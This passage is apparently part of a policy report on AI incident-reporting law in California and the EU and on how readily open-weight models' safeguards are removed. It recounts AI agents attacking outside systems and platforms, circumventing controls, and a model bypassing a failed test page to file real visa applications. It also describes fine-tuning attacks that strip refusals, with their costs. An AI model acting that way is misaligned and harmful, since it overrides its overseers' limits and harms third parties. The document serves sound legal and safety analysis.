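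It is debatable whether Anthropic lost control of Claude. The models broke into computers, roughly as their testers had asked, but they broke into the wrong ones. A developer could call this a configuration error by its own staff. But a model that sees signs that its target is real and attacks anyway is no longer operating within the limits its developer meant to set. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so either description is possible, but neither makes the cases reportable without an injury.

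The deception category fits Claude less well than it fits OpenAI's agents. A malicious package may deceive the people who download it, but SB 53 covers only deception of the developer. This conclusion is open to doubt because it relies on Anthropic's own investigation. According to LawAI, nothing in SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services order a technical investigation or demand a follow-up report, so the state would have had little means of checking Anthropic's findings.

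### Did anyone have to report?

California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the mandatory threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which cites Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Pho also reported that Wiener considers this a mistake. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says it is "unclear" whether any of the past year's incidents, including Hugging Face, met the threshold.

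The Hugging Face case seems better described as "unclear", because its classification depends entirely on the deception category, which no court has interpreted. The officials' answer is probably also right for the four Claude cases.

The state might have learned something from large developers' regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight. But a company summarises only the assessments it has chosen to carry out. As LawAI notes, it can therefore limit what the state learns by assessing less thoroughly.

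OpenAI did notify the European Commission's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, though EU law may not have required that either. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which LawAI thinks probably means physical objects. The Commission's non-binding guidelines add "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model". Their examples include a model exfiltrating its own weights, so LawAI reads the guidelines as covering attacks by a model as well as attacks on one.

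OpenAI seems not to have read them so broadly. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this. So the EU learned about the Hugging Face incident partly because of its rules and partly because OpenAI chose to tell it.

### California's response

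OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

On September 18, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). A governor cannot amend a statute by executive order, so he directed the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend amendments by November 16. Under item 3(d), the agency is to advise on widening the definition of critical safety incidents to cover various kinds of "loss-of-control incidents", including those that had recently come to light at large developers.

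The order also mentions agents that had worked to hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". This is a problem for any reporting deadline that runs from discovery, because a company that does not look for incidents has nothing to report. LawAI therefore wants developers to have a duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures.

The governor's office lists the main proposals of the agency's November report in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include wider incident reporting and a state power to cap recursive self-improvement. The office justifies them by citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

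AB 1 would put much of this into law. Bauer-Kahan's office says the bill extends the reporting duty to the loss-of-control incidents of the past summer. The bill would also shorten the deadlines:

| | Ordinary deadline | Imminent risk to life |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | 24 hours |
| Amended RAISE Act | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 24 hours |
| AB 1 | 24 hours | 1 hour |

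AB 1's wider definition of a critical safety incident matters more than its shorter deadlines, because even a one-hour deadline applies only to events that meet the definition. Under the wider definition, the hospital example above could become reportable before a patient is hurt. Two of the bill's other changes would also help settle the doubts about Hugging Face. Lowering the computing threshold to 10^25 operations would make it more likely that an unreleased model counts as a frontier model, and the one-casualty threshold would make it easier to show that catastrophic risk has increased.

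If a company must report within an hour, its first report will contain little detail. The company may know only that an agent is somewhere it should not be, and the engineers writing the report are the ones who should be shutting the agent down. SB 53 makes later amendments to a report optional, which is tolerable after 15 days of investigation but not after one hour. The Legislature would need to pair the new deadlines with a requirement that companies update their first reports.

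### Self-improvement as a catastrophic risk

AB 1 would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. The governor's office describes this as a model designing its own successor without human input. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues use the term for the point when AI fully automates AI research and development, which they warn could cause an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in capability.

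The argument for including the use of models to build more capable models is that every other part of the definition depends on visible harm or a foreseeable route to it. If each generation of models builds a more capable one within weeks, the state may have no time to respond once harm appears. People may also stop understanding how the newest models work. An early legal trigger would make developers examine the process of models building their successors.

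But self-improvement is an activity, and it comes in degrees. If Northlake's models proposed, wrote and ran all of the company's experiments while one employee approved a plan each Friday, the strict wording "without human input" would not count this as recursive self-improvement, even though the employee's approval might mean very little. If the law instead covered any substantial use of AI in AI research, it would always cover every leading developer, and the label would no longer distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

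The change could also affect incident reporting. If AB 1 keeps SB 53's deception category and a model misled its developer to speed up work on its successor, the deception would be easier to classify as a critical safety incident, because no one would have to explain how it might lead to 50 deaths.

A separate bill, SB 27, would limit AI research directly. Mowshowitz says it would cap the share of computing that companies can devote to this research and make them wait before using new models for it. He supports both SB 27 and AB 1 but expects "very good objections" to SB 27's key provisions. He also mentions an OpenAI employee who likes AB 1 but worries about proportional computing caps.

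### Where to draw the line on loss of control

A definition of loss of control has to separate an escape from an ordinary fault, because software constantly does unexpected things. Suppose Northlake's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and in one task out of 10,000 an agent does something nobody asked for, such as deleting the wrong file. If every such event were reportable, Northlake alone would file 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year. If ten of those were serious warnings, only one report in 3,650 would be useful to officials. SB 53 has the opposite problem, since a year of break-ins by AI agents may have produced no mandatory reports.

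Another Anthropic disclosure shows how hard the middle cases are. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

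The model hit an obstacle on a live government system and found its own way around it, which is a small version of what went wrong at Hugging Face. A regulator looking for early signs of trouble would probably want to know about this, even though nobody was harmed and a badly written script with the wrong web address could have had the same effect.

LawAI proposes listing observable events instead of relying on a general idea of control. Its list includes a model circumventing its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, unauthorised access to unreleased weights, and damage to or disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers would have to report these events whether or not anyone was harmed. They would also have to report near misses and anything else they consider material to public safety, public health or national security.

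This works well for the 2026 cases. The Hugging Face incident involved both circumvented controls and a cyberattack. The Claude intrusions might not count as circumvention, because a mistake had already opened the internet connection, but they would count as cyberattacks. Whether the visa forms were covered would depend on the provisions for near misses and other material events, which seems about right for a borderline case.

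The phrase "circumventing controls" is broad. A coding agent that finds one command blocked and uses another to finish its work has technically circumvented a control, and this may happen thousands of times on a busy day. The Legislature could narrow the phrase to controls that keep a model inside its assigned environment or that let the developer monitor and stop it. That would exclude most trivial workarounds but still cover falsified transcripts.

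An earlier law suggests that defining "critical safety incident" will take time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a federal AI proposal, compared the term with those in a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. The institute argues that nobody can enforce a reporting duty until its terms are defined. LawAI wants the Office of Emergency Services to be able to add categories by regulation, which would be faster than amending the statute but give developers less certainty about future duties.

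The business groups that called SB 53's terms subjective in 2025 could object to an open-ended duty to report loss of control on similar grounds. Mowshowitz expects some critics to say that AB 1 favours the largest laboratories, and replies that the bill would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. The bill's supporters include California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose department is a co-sponsor, and several employees of the companies it would regulate. Bauer-Kahan's office defends the bill on the grounds that accountability "cannot rely simply on the companies' willingness to share information".

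In October, the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a federal process for reporting them, according to Hoefer. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own, but only if that standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. If the federal government adopted a narrower definition than AB 1's, companies would have to track two sets of reportable events.

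Another criticism is that all of these laws cover too few models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and the agents people build with them. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold, and the person who releases such a worm may not be a developer.

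## What tampering does to a model and how well models resist it

In most of the 2026 incidents, the developer was still running the model and could switch it off. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, so the safeguards trained into the weights have to work on their own. Current evidence suggests these safeguards rarely survive a determined attempt to remove them. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better, but the best evidence for it comes from small models and one area of biology.

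### Why trained refusals come off

In pretraining, the longest stage of training, a model learns most of what it knows from an enormous amount of text. The developer then fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of examples that show how to respond, including when to refuse. Fine-tuning mostly changes how the model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier researchers who described what fine-tuning adds as a "wrapper" on top of the model's existing abilities.

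A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may still be able to explain it. Someone who wants the explanation only has to change the model's tendency to refuse, without teaching it any biology. That tendency depends on the same weights as the rest of the model's behavior, so further training can change it.

Safeguards can also weaken by accident. If a law firm fine-tunes a model on its old contracts, the training teaches it to write good contracts but does nothing to preserve its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested a safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text soon made it ineffective.

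A person who runs a model on their own machine can also tamper with it without training it, by altering its internal activity while it produces an answer. This leaves the weights unchanged.

### Safeguards that stay on the server

A host runs its screening software and customer checks on its own servers, so the file of model weights doesn't include them. If Northlake, the fictional developer from earlier sections, publishes the file or a thief copies it, whoever obtains it can run the model without those safeguards.

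Some developers release screening software along with the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can easily switch it off. The software still helps honest companies avoid accidents and may deter people with little skill.

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to correct its mistakes. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that year, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month.

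Only one person needs the skill to remove a safeguard, because that person can post the altered copy for everyone else. Casper and colleagues say that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise, but Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that it has become much easier and more popular within a few months. The largest models are a partial exception because they need expensive hardware. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the risk of tampering with those models.

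### What a law might mean by tamper resistance

A law that required "tamper resistance" without defining it could be asking for any of these properties:

- Durable refusals: the model still refuses dangerous requests after someone has fine-tuned it.
- Missing knowledge: the model never acquired the dangerous knowledge, and an attacker would struggle to add it.
- Secure weights: outsiders cannot obtain the weights.

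A model can have one of these without the others. If Northlake's model contains nothing useful about nerve agents, it may comply with a request to help make one but give worthless instructions. A test that counted refusals would fail this model, even though the model poses little danger on that topic. Durable refusals would be more useful against harms that take no special knowledge, such as writing threats, because there are no particular facts to leave out of the model.

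Secure weights keep the hosted safeguards working, but a developer that publishes its weights has given up this protection by choice.

Some developers and researchers are looking for a compromise between publishing weights and withholding them. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026. Selected security partners tested it first, other users then got access through Z.AI's servers, and the weights came last. Staging gives a developer time to find problems before release becomes irreversible, but it doesn't make the published weights harder to change. Developers could also publish encrypted weights, so that people can run the model only with the developer's cooperation. According to Casper and colleagues, current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, while Northlake's has 500 billion.

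### Training a model against simulated attacks

In 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It exposes a model to simulated tampering before release, as follows:

1. The developer takes a finished model and adds an ordinary safeguard that makes it do badly on a dangerous subject.
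2. A program attacks a copy of the model by fine-tuning it for 64 steps. In each step, the computer adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of examples.
3. The program measures how far the attack succeeded.
4. It adjusts the original model so that the same attack would work less well, while trying to preserve the model's other abilities.
5. It repeats the process, 750 times in the main experiments, with a variety of attacks.

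The adjustment in step 4 tries to make this total as small as possible:

a × (resistance loss after the simulated attack) + b × (loss on ordinary text)

A loss measures how badly the model does at a task, so lower is better. The numbers a and b set the balance between resistance and general usefulness. In the biology experiments, a was 4 and b was 1.

The definition of the resistance loss mattered a great deal. When the researchers rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible, the errors rose for the first few steps and then the attacker recovered. Rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked copy spread its guesses over many possible next words, worked better and eventually blocked the simulated attacker at every step.

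The team tested TAR on a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, using multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but require expertise close to weapons work. Random guessing would yield 25%. This table gives the biology results, averaged over 26 attacks, most of which ran for 500 steps. RMU is an earlier method for erasing knowledge from a finished model.

| | No defence | RMU | TAR |
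|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, before attack | 70.5% | 31.2% | 28.1% |
| Dangerous biology, after attack | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% |
| General knowledge, before attack | 67.3% | 65.8% | 54.7% |

RMU performed almost as well as TAR before tampering but worse afterward. A regulator who tested only the untampered models would have seen little difference between them.

Across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, TAR lowered the model's general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a loss few companies would accept in a commercial product. TAR was also less resistant to some forms of fine-tuning that differed from the simulated ones. It was much less effective at protecting refusals than at blocking harmful knowledge. After tampering, harmful requests still succeeded more than 60% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

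O'Brien and colleagues later left TAR out of their comparisons, partly because independent tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model's writing less fluent.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent the problem earlier, reasoning that an attacker would find it much harder to bring out knowledge that a model had never acquired. To test this, they trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used all of the text for some models and a filtered version for others.

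The filter worked in stages:

1. Another AI model drew up a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on biology related to weapons.
2. A program searched the training text for those terms. More than 90% of documents contained too few of them to raise concern and went straight through.
3. In the strictest version, the program deleted every flagged document. In a milder version, during the last part of training, a small program that judges the meaning of a text reviewed the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones.

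The filtering used less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but they scored no better than chance on the harder of two biology tests, in which a model couldn't compare the possible answers.

The researchers then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of weapons-related biology. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Training on Wikipedia text, which had defeated circuit breaking, didn't improve the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

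The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, and they answered well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. A person who can already find the right passage gains less from the model, though its help with interpreting the passage might still help a novice a lot.

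The models were also small and not very capable. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer about half of the standard biology questions. Those questions test factual knowledge, not the ability to guide someone through laboratory work. A frontier model might infer some of the missing facts from the rest of its training, but nobody has shown how likely that is.

Filtering probably won't work for every harm either. Unlike dangerous biology, abusive language and a willingness to comply with harmful requests don't depend on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and experiments on filtering toxic text have had mixed results. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology, which often made the filtered models better at answering the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the false texts still familiarised the models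 with biology and helped them guess.

### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Research groups have usually tested their own defences with their own attacks, so their results are hard to compare. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied the same nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. Two were harmless fine-tuning of the sort a business might do, six were malicious fine-tuning, and one altered the model's internal activity. The team tried 40 settings for each attack on each model and kept the most damaging.

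They scored each tampered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. This limit matters because crude tampering can badly damage a model's general abilities. Without the limit, one model's general score fell from 59% to 18%. That model would comply with almost any request, but its answers might not be much use to a criminal.

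All 21 models failed to resist tampering. The worst attack on each raised its harmfulness score above 0.74, and for the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, those scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, though by less. In a smaller trial, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as smaller models in the same families, so size alone offers no obvious protection.

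Five of the 21 models came with published defences. TAR did best on the worst-case score, lowering it from 0.88 to 0.76, but the TAR model scored only about 18% on the general test, against about 45% for the undefended version. The team also applied seven defences itself, each to three models. None of them reliably withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful.

Defences did better against a weak attacker. In one trial, the researchers limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its training data harmful. A defence called Booster, tuned for this attack, cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, every version of the defences in that trial ended with a harmfulness score of 0.82 or higher. A company could truthfully advertise the first result, but a customer would learn very little from it about how well the model resists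 a serious attacker.

TamperBench tested only whether models keep refusing. It did not cover models with filtered training data, so its results don't contradict those of *Deep Ignorance*.

### What tampering costs

Developers of defences often report that their models withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps. Casper and colleagues reviewed the field and concluded that the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. *Deep Ignorance* reports resistance to 10,000 steps, but this result comes from its own attacks, so it also needs outside confirmation.

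Even thousands of steps may not be much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues remark that such an attack "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars". They present this as a possibility, not a measurement, and minutes seems too short for the longest attacks. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $100 (2 × 17 × $3) at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour.

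Larger models cost more to attack. If the cost is proportional to the number of weights, the same attack on Northlake's model would cost about 72 times as much, or roughly $7,000. It would take about 9 × 10^20 operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. That is less than one hundred-thousandth of the computing that Northlake used to train the model, so a law that identifies dangerous activity by counting operations would not cover the attack.

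Attackers may find good data harder to get than computing power. The biology text used in these attacks came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues think collecting comparable material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Dangerous data would probably be harder to assemble. But this obstacle protects only models that lack the knowledge, since an attacker needs very little data to remove refusals from a model that already has it.

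### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out what a capable attacker could turn it into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the experiment. The OpenAI team played an attacker with expert staff, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used the company's own training methods.

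They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities remained intact. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

The version OpenAI planned to publish scored zero on one set of questions about the stages of making and releasing a biological weapon, because it always refused. The tampered version beat the approximate expert score of 20%. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It did slightly better than OpenAI's hosted model o3 on one of the company's biology tests and worse on the others. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI, in which the tampered version and o3 scored about the same.

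The extra training added little in hacking. Neither the tampered model nor o3 could complete any of the exercises on simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI compared these results with its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach this threshold even after the tampering. The company also found that other open-weight models already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests, so releasing gpt-oss would add little risk.

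The comparison with other models is a weaker argument than the result measured against the threshold. OpenAI didn't tamper with the other models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, such a comparison misses small increases in danger that add up over successive releases.

Their results also complicate the case for filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several other biology sources. It found no clear effect when it compared gpt-oss with a similar model whose biology data it had not halved. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the effectiveness of filtering depends heavily on how a developer does it. A company's truthful statement that it filtered its data therefore doesn't establish that its model lacks the hazardous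 knowledge.

The reassurance about gpt-oss applies only to that model at that time. OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology in July 2025. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models lag the best hosted models by six to twelve months. If that held, open-weight models would have reached a similar level between January and July 2026.

Few developers have published anything comparable. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, none mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only gpt-oss came with tampering tests. The documentation for the other nine, including Z.AI's GLM-4.5, reported no such tests, though some developers may have run them without reporting them. Published expectations have since risen, and Tse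 and colleagues now call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release.

### What a rule could measure

| Measurement | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after a set range of attacks | Whether refusals survive those attacks | Attacks outside the range |
| Dangerous abilities after expert tampering | How the altered model compares with human experts and existing models | Attackers with better data or later tools |
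| Dangerous knowledge before and after fine-tuning | Whether filtering worked, and how much training it withstood | Information that a user supplies |
| Attempted break-ins at the developer | Whether a given team could obtain the weights | More skilled attackers and dishonest staff |

A rule could require a developer to run these tests and publish the results, because companies and researchers already know how to do all of them. It would not be sensible to require proof that nobody can tamper with a model, because a test shows only that particular attackers failed, and someone else may later find a better method.

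The rule would have to describe the attack in some detail, because the number of steps means little without the number of examples in each. An attack of 500 steps with 64 examples per step uses 32,000 examples, while one of 2,000 steps with eight per step uses only 16,000, despite having four times as many steps. Developers should therefore report steps, data, computing and cost together, along with how much general ability the tampered model kept. It would also help to have someone other than the developer choose the attacks, because defences have done much worse in outside tests.

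The hardest choice is how strong an attacker to assume. A hobbyist might spend $100 on an attack, while OpenAI's test assumed a budget in the millions. A model could pass at the lower budget and fail at the higher one. Researchers can report both results, but a legislature or regulator has to decide which attackers a published model should withstand.

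## Legal duties to prevent unsafe modification

SB 1047 would have required developers to plan for other people modifying their models. Legislators rewrote this duty several times in 2024, largely because critics said that nobody who published a model's weights could meet it. SB 53 kept little of it. The EU's Code of Practice now comes closer than SB 53 to requiring tamper resistance.

### The spring 2024 text

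Early drafts of SB 1047 relied on the term "hazardous capability", which a model had if someone could use it to cause one of the bill's listed harms. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the March draft counted a capability even if it "would not manifest but for fine tuning and posttraining modifications" by outside experts.

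Suppose Northlake, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, trains a model that refuses every question about nerve agents. Outside chemists fine-tune a copy for a week, and the copy then coaches a novice through making one. Under the March draft, Northlake's original model would count as having had a hazardous capability all along. This test made sense for models that strangers might tamper with, but the draft didn't limit how much time, money or data the experts could use. With enough of all three, they might teach the subject to a model that had known nothing about it.

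Before training a model, a developer had to consider whether it could reasonably rule out such capabilities, allowing for later modifications. The committee expected that most developers could not do this in advance. Those developers had to take several precautions:

- protect the model against unauthorised access, misuse and "unsafe modification"
- be able to shut down every copy
- before release, take reasonable steps to stop people from turning the model into a dangerous derivative
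- set reasonable requirements for anyone who developed a derivative
- keep reviewing their safeguards, as far as reasonably necessary, so that users "cannot remove or bypass" them

A developer that published its weights had little hope of doing the last of these, because fine-tuning removes trained refusals so cheaply.

In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the term "hazardous capability" and the sentence about outside experts. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to write a safety and security protocol, its plan for managing risk, that explained "how the testing procedure assesses the risks associated with post-training modifications". Developers could therefore choose who would tamper with the model during testing and how hard they would try. A brief test by an inexperienced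 employee would have revealed much less than OpenAI's expert tampering tests on gpt-oss, but a developer could have described either procedure in detail.

### Copies "controlled by the developer"

The final bill also required developers to have "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" in place before training began. These had to protect "the covered model and all covered model derivatives controlled by the developer" against unauthorised access, misuse and "unsafe post-training modifications". A covered model was one large enough for the bill to regulate, and the derivatives included unmodified copies.

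The bill did not define "controlled", but most cases seem fairly clear:

| Copy of Northlake's model | Controlled by Northlake? |
|---|---|
| On Northlake's own servers | Yes |
| Customised by a client through Northlake's fine-tuning service | Yes, if Northlake still hosts it |
| Held by a cloud company that must delete it on Northlake's orders | Probably |
| Stolen by an intruder | No, once the intruder has it |
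| Downloaded from a public website | No |

A licence that forbids misuse probably would not have given Northlake control of a downloaded copy. Northlake could have sued a stranger who broke the licence, but it could not have stopped the copy from running.

Day to day, the duty would mainly have affected hosted fine-tuning. If a client uploaded training examples that taught the model to answer questions about weapons, Northlake would have needed a reasonable way to catch this, such as screening the examples or testing the customised model before the client could use it. The duty also covered preventing theft, and developers would have had to consider "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded adversaries such as foreign intelligence services.

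Some of the bill's other duties had no such limit. A developer had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent them from causing it. The bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk also covered risks from derivatives. In his *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), Mowshowitz interprets the bill as leaving the original developer responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned cheaply. Northlake therefore had to consider what others would do with the weights before publishing them, though it had no duty to safeguard their copies.

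### The duty to shut a model down

The March draft required a developer to be able to stop a model, including all copies and derivatives, on all computers and storage devices. The Senate Judiciary Committee called this a "kill switch". Nobody can stop every copy of a model once people have downloaded the weights.

By early June the bill's author had limited the shutdown duty to machines possessed or controlled by the developer or by a company that ran a large computing cluster. The bill also exempted some copies people had received under a standard licence. The California Chamber of Commerce called these exclusions hard to interpret and insufficient. It argued that developers would still have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control, "impeding their ability to open-source their models".

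The Assembly committee rewrote the definition so that a developer could put the switch in the hardware that trained or ran a model, without changing the model. It assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The rewrite limited the duty for derivatives to those the developer controlled, but it put no such limit on "a covered model", so a critic could still have argued that the duty applied to published models. The California Legislature corrected this in the final text by limiting the duty to models and derivatives the developer controlled. The developer also had to be able to halt a model's training.

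The protocol had to set out when the developer would order a shutdown. The developer also had to consider whether stopping the model would disrupt critical infrastructure. If hospitals relied on Northlake's model to direct ambulances, for example, switching it off without warning could cause deaths.

Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, replied to critics who said that open-weight models could not comply. He argued that, on the contrary, the bill gave those models a special exemption. He also considered the exemption dangerous, because nobody could shut down a published model if that became necessary. Both points seem right. The amendment made the duty possible to meet by exempting the copies that would be hardest to stop.

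One other provision, which might have reached a few of those copies, required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off any customer using enough computing to train a covered model. A company running a published model on that scale could have lost access to the cluster, but a person running a tampered copy on a few rented chips would not have been affected. California's AB 1 would have the same problem, because a state order to suspend a model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

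### Would the bill have ended open release?

Critics argued that nobody can guarantee a published model will stay safe after other people modify it. If the law held developers responsible for modified copies, they said, the only safe course would be never to publish. The trade group Chamber of Progress complained that developers would have to guard against harm caused by "subsequent third parties who make use of the model" as well as by the model itself.

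The Assembly committee shared some of this concern. It observed that the original developer would be responsible for "guaranteeing the safety" of copies that others had fine-tuned up to a set limit, and added: "It is not clear that this is possible." Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. According to OpenAI's guidance, a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one token for every 65 million in the original training. The committee's solution was to let regulators change the limit as evidence came in, and it kept the developer responsible for copies fine-tuned below that limit.

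The sponsors replied that the bill never required a guarantee. Even the June text, which required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, stated that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". In August 2024, Senator Wiener replaced reasonable assurance with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. Calvin explains that the change allowed for unexpected model behaviour and for harms that developers cannot foresee.

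Other August amendments eased the burden on open-weight developers. The state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill no longer named full shutdown or deletion as remedies a court could order, though the Attorney General could still ask for an injunction. Developers no longer had to specify their tests before training. That made it easier to test for tampering, since a developer cannot know before a model exists which attacks will work on it.

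The sponsors' reply works for the duties that required only reasonable care. The ban on release was different, because it depended on how much risk remained, however careful the developer had been. Suppose Northlake has two models ready to publish:

- Model C: after expert tampering, it gives no more help with weapons than models that anyone can already download.
- Model D: after $100 of fine-tuning, it guides novices through growing a dangerous pathogen, which no public model can do.

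Northlake could probably have published Model C, since releasing it would add little danger and benefit many people. Publishing Model D would probably have been unlawful, because its refusals would do almost nothing to reduce the risk once the weights were public. Northlake might still have been able to offer Model D through its own servers, with screening and identity checks.

The critics were therefore right that SB 1047 could have ended open release for some models. The bill's supporters most wanted to keep those models from the public, and in June 2024 the Assembly committee believed that no existing model was large enough to be covered. The harder cases are models between C and D. A developer cannot take back a release if someone later finds a better way to tamper with the model, and a cautious lawyer might advise against publishing a model that a court would have allowed. Universities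 and small companies would then have lost a useful model for no gain in safety.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

The argument started again in July 2026 with the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on July 22 that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Some US officials reportedly wanted to ban American businesses from using Chinese ones.

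Two days later, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI and Google joined them within days of the Axios story, and more than 200 eventually signed.

The letter's signers concede much of what worried SB 1047's supporters, accepting that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". They still oppose a ban, arguing that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find weaknesses in an open model and develop safeguards for it. They add that closed models can also be stolen or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. They want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

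Waiting for demonstrated harm is riskier with open weights than with hosted models, because the developer cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in Anthropic's statement on open-weights models (July 27, 2026) that the company had "never advocated for a ban" and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Amodei argued that open weights may carry a higher risk of misuse because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and because nobody can withdraw them. Banning American businesses from using them would not help, since those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

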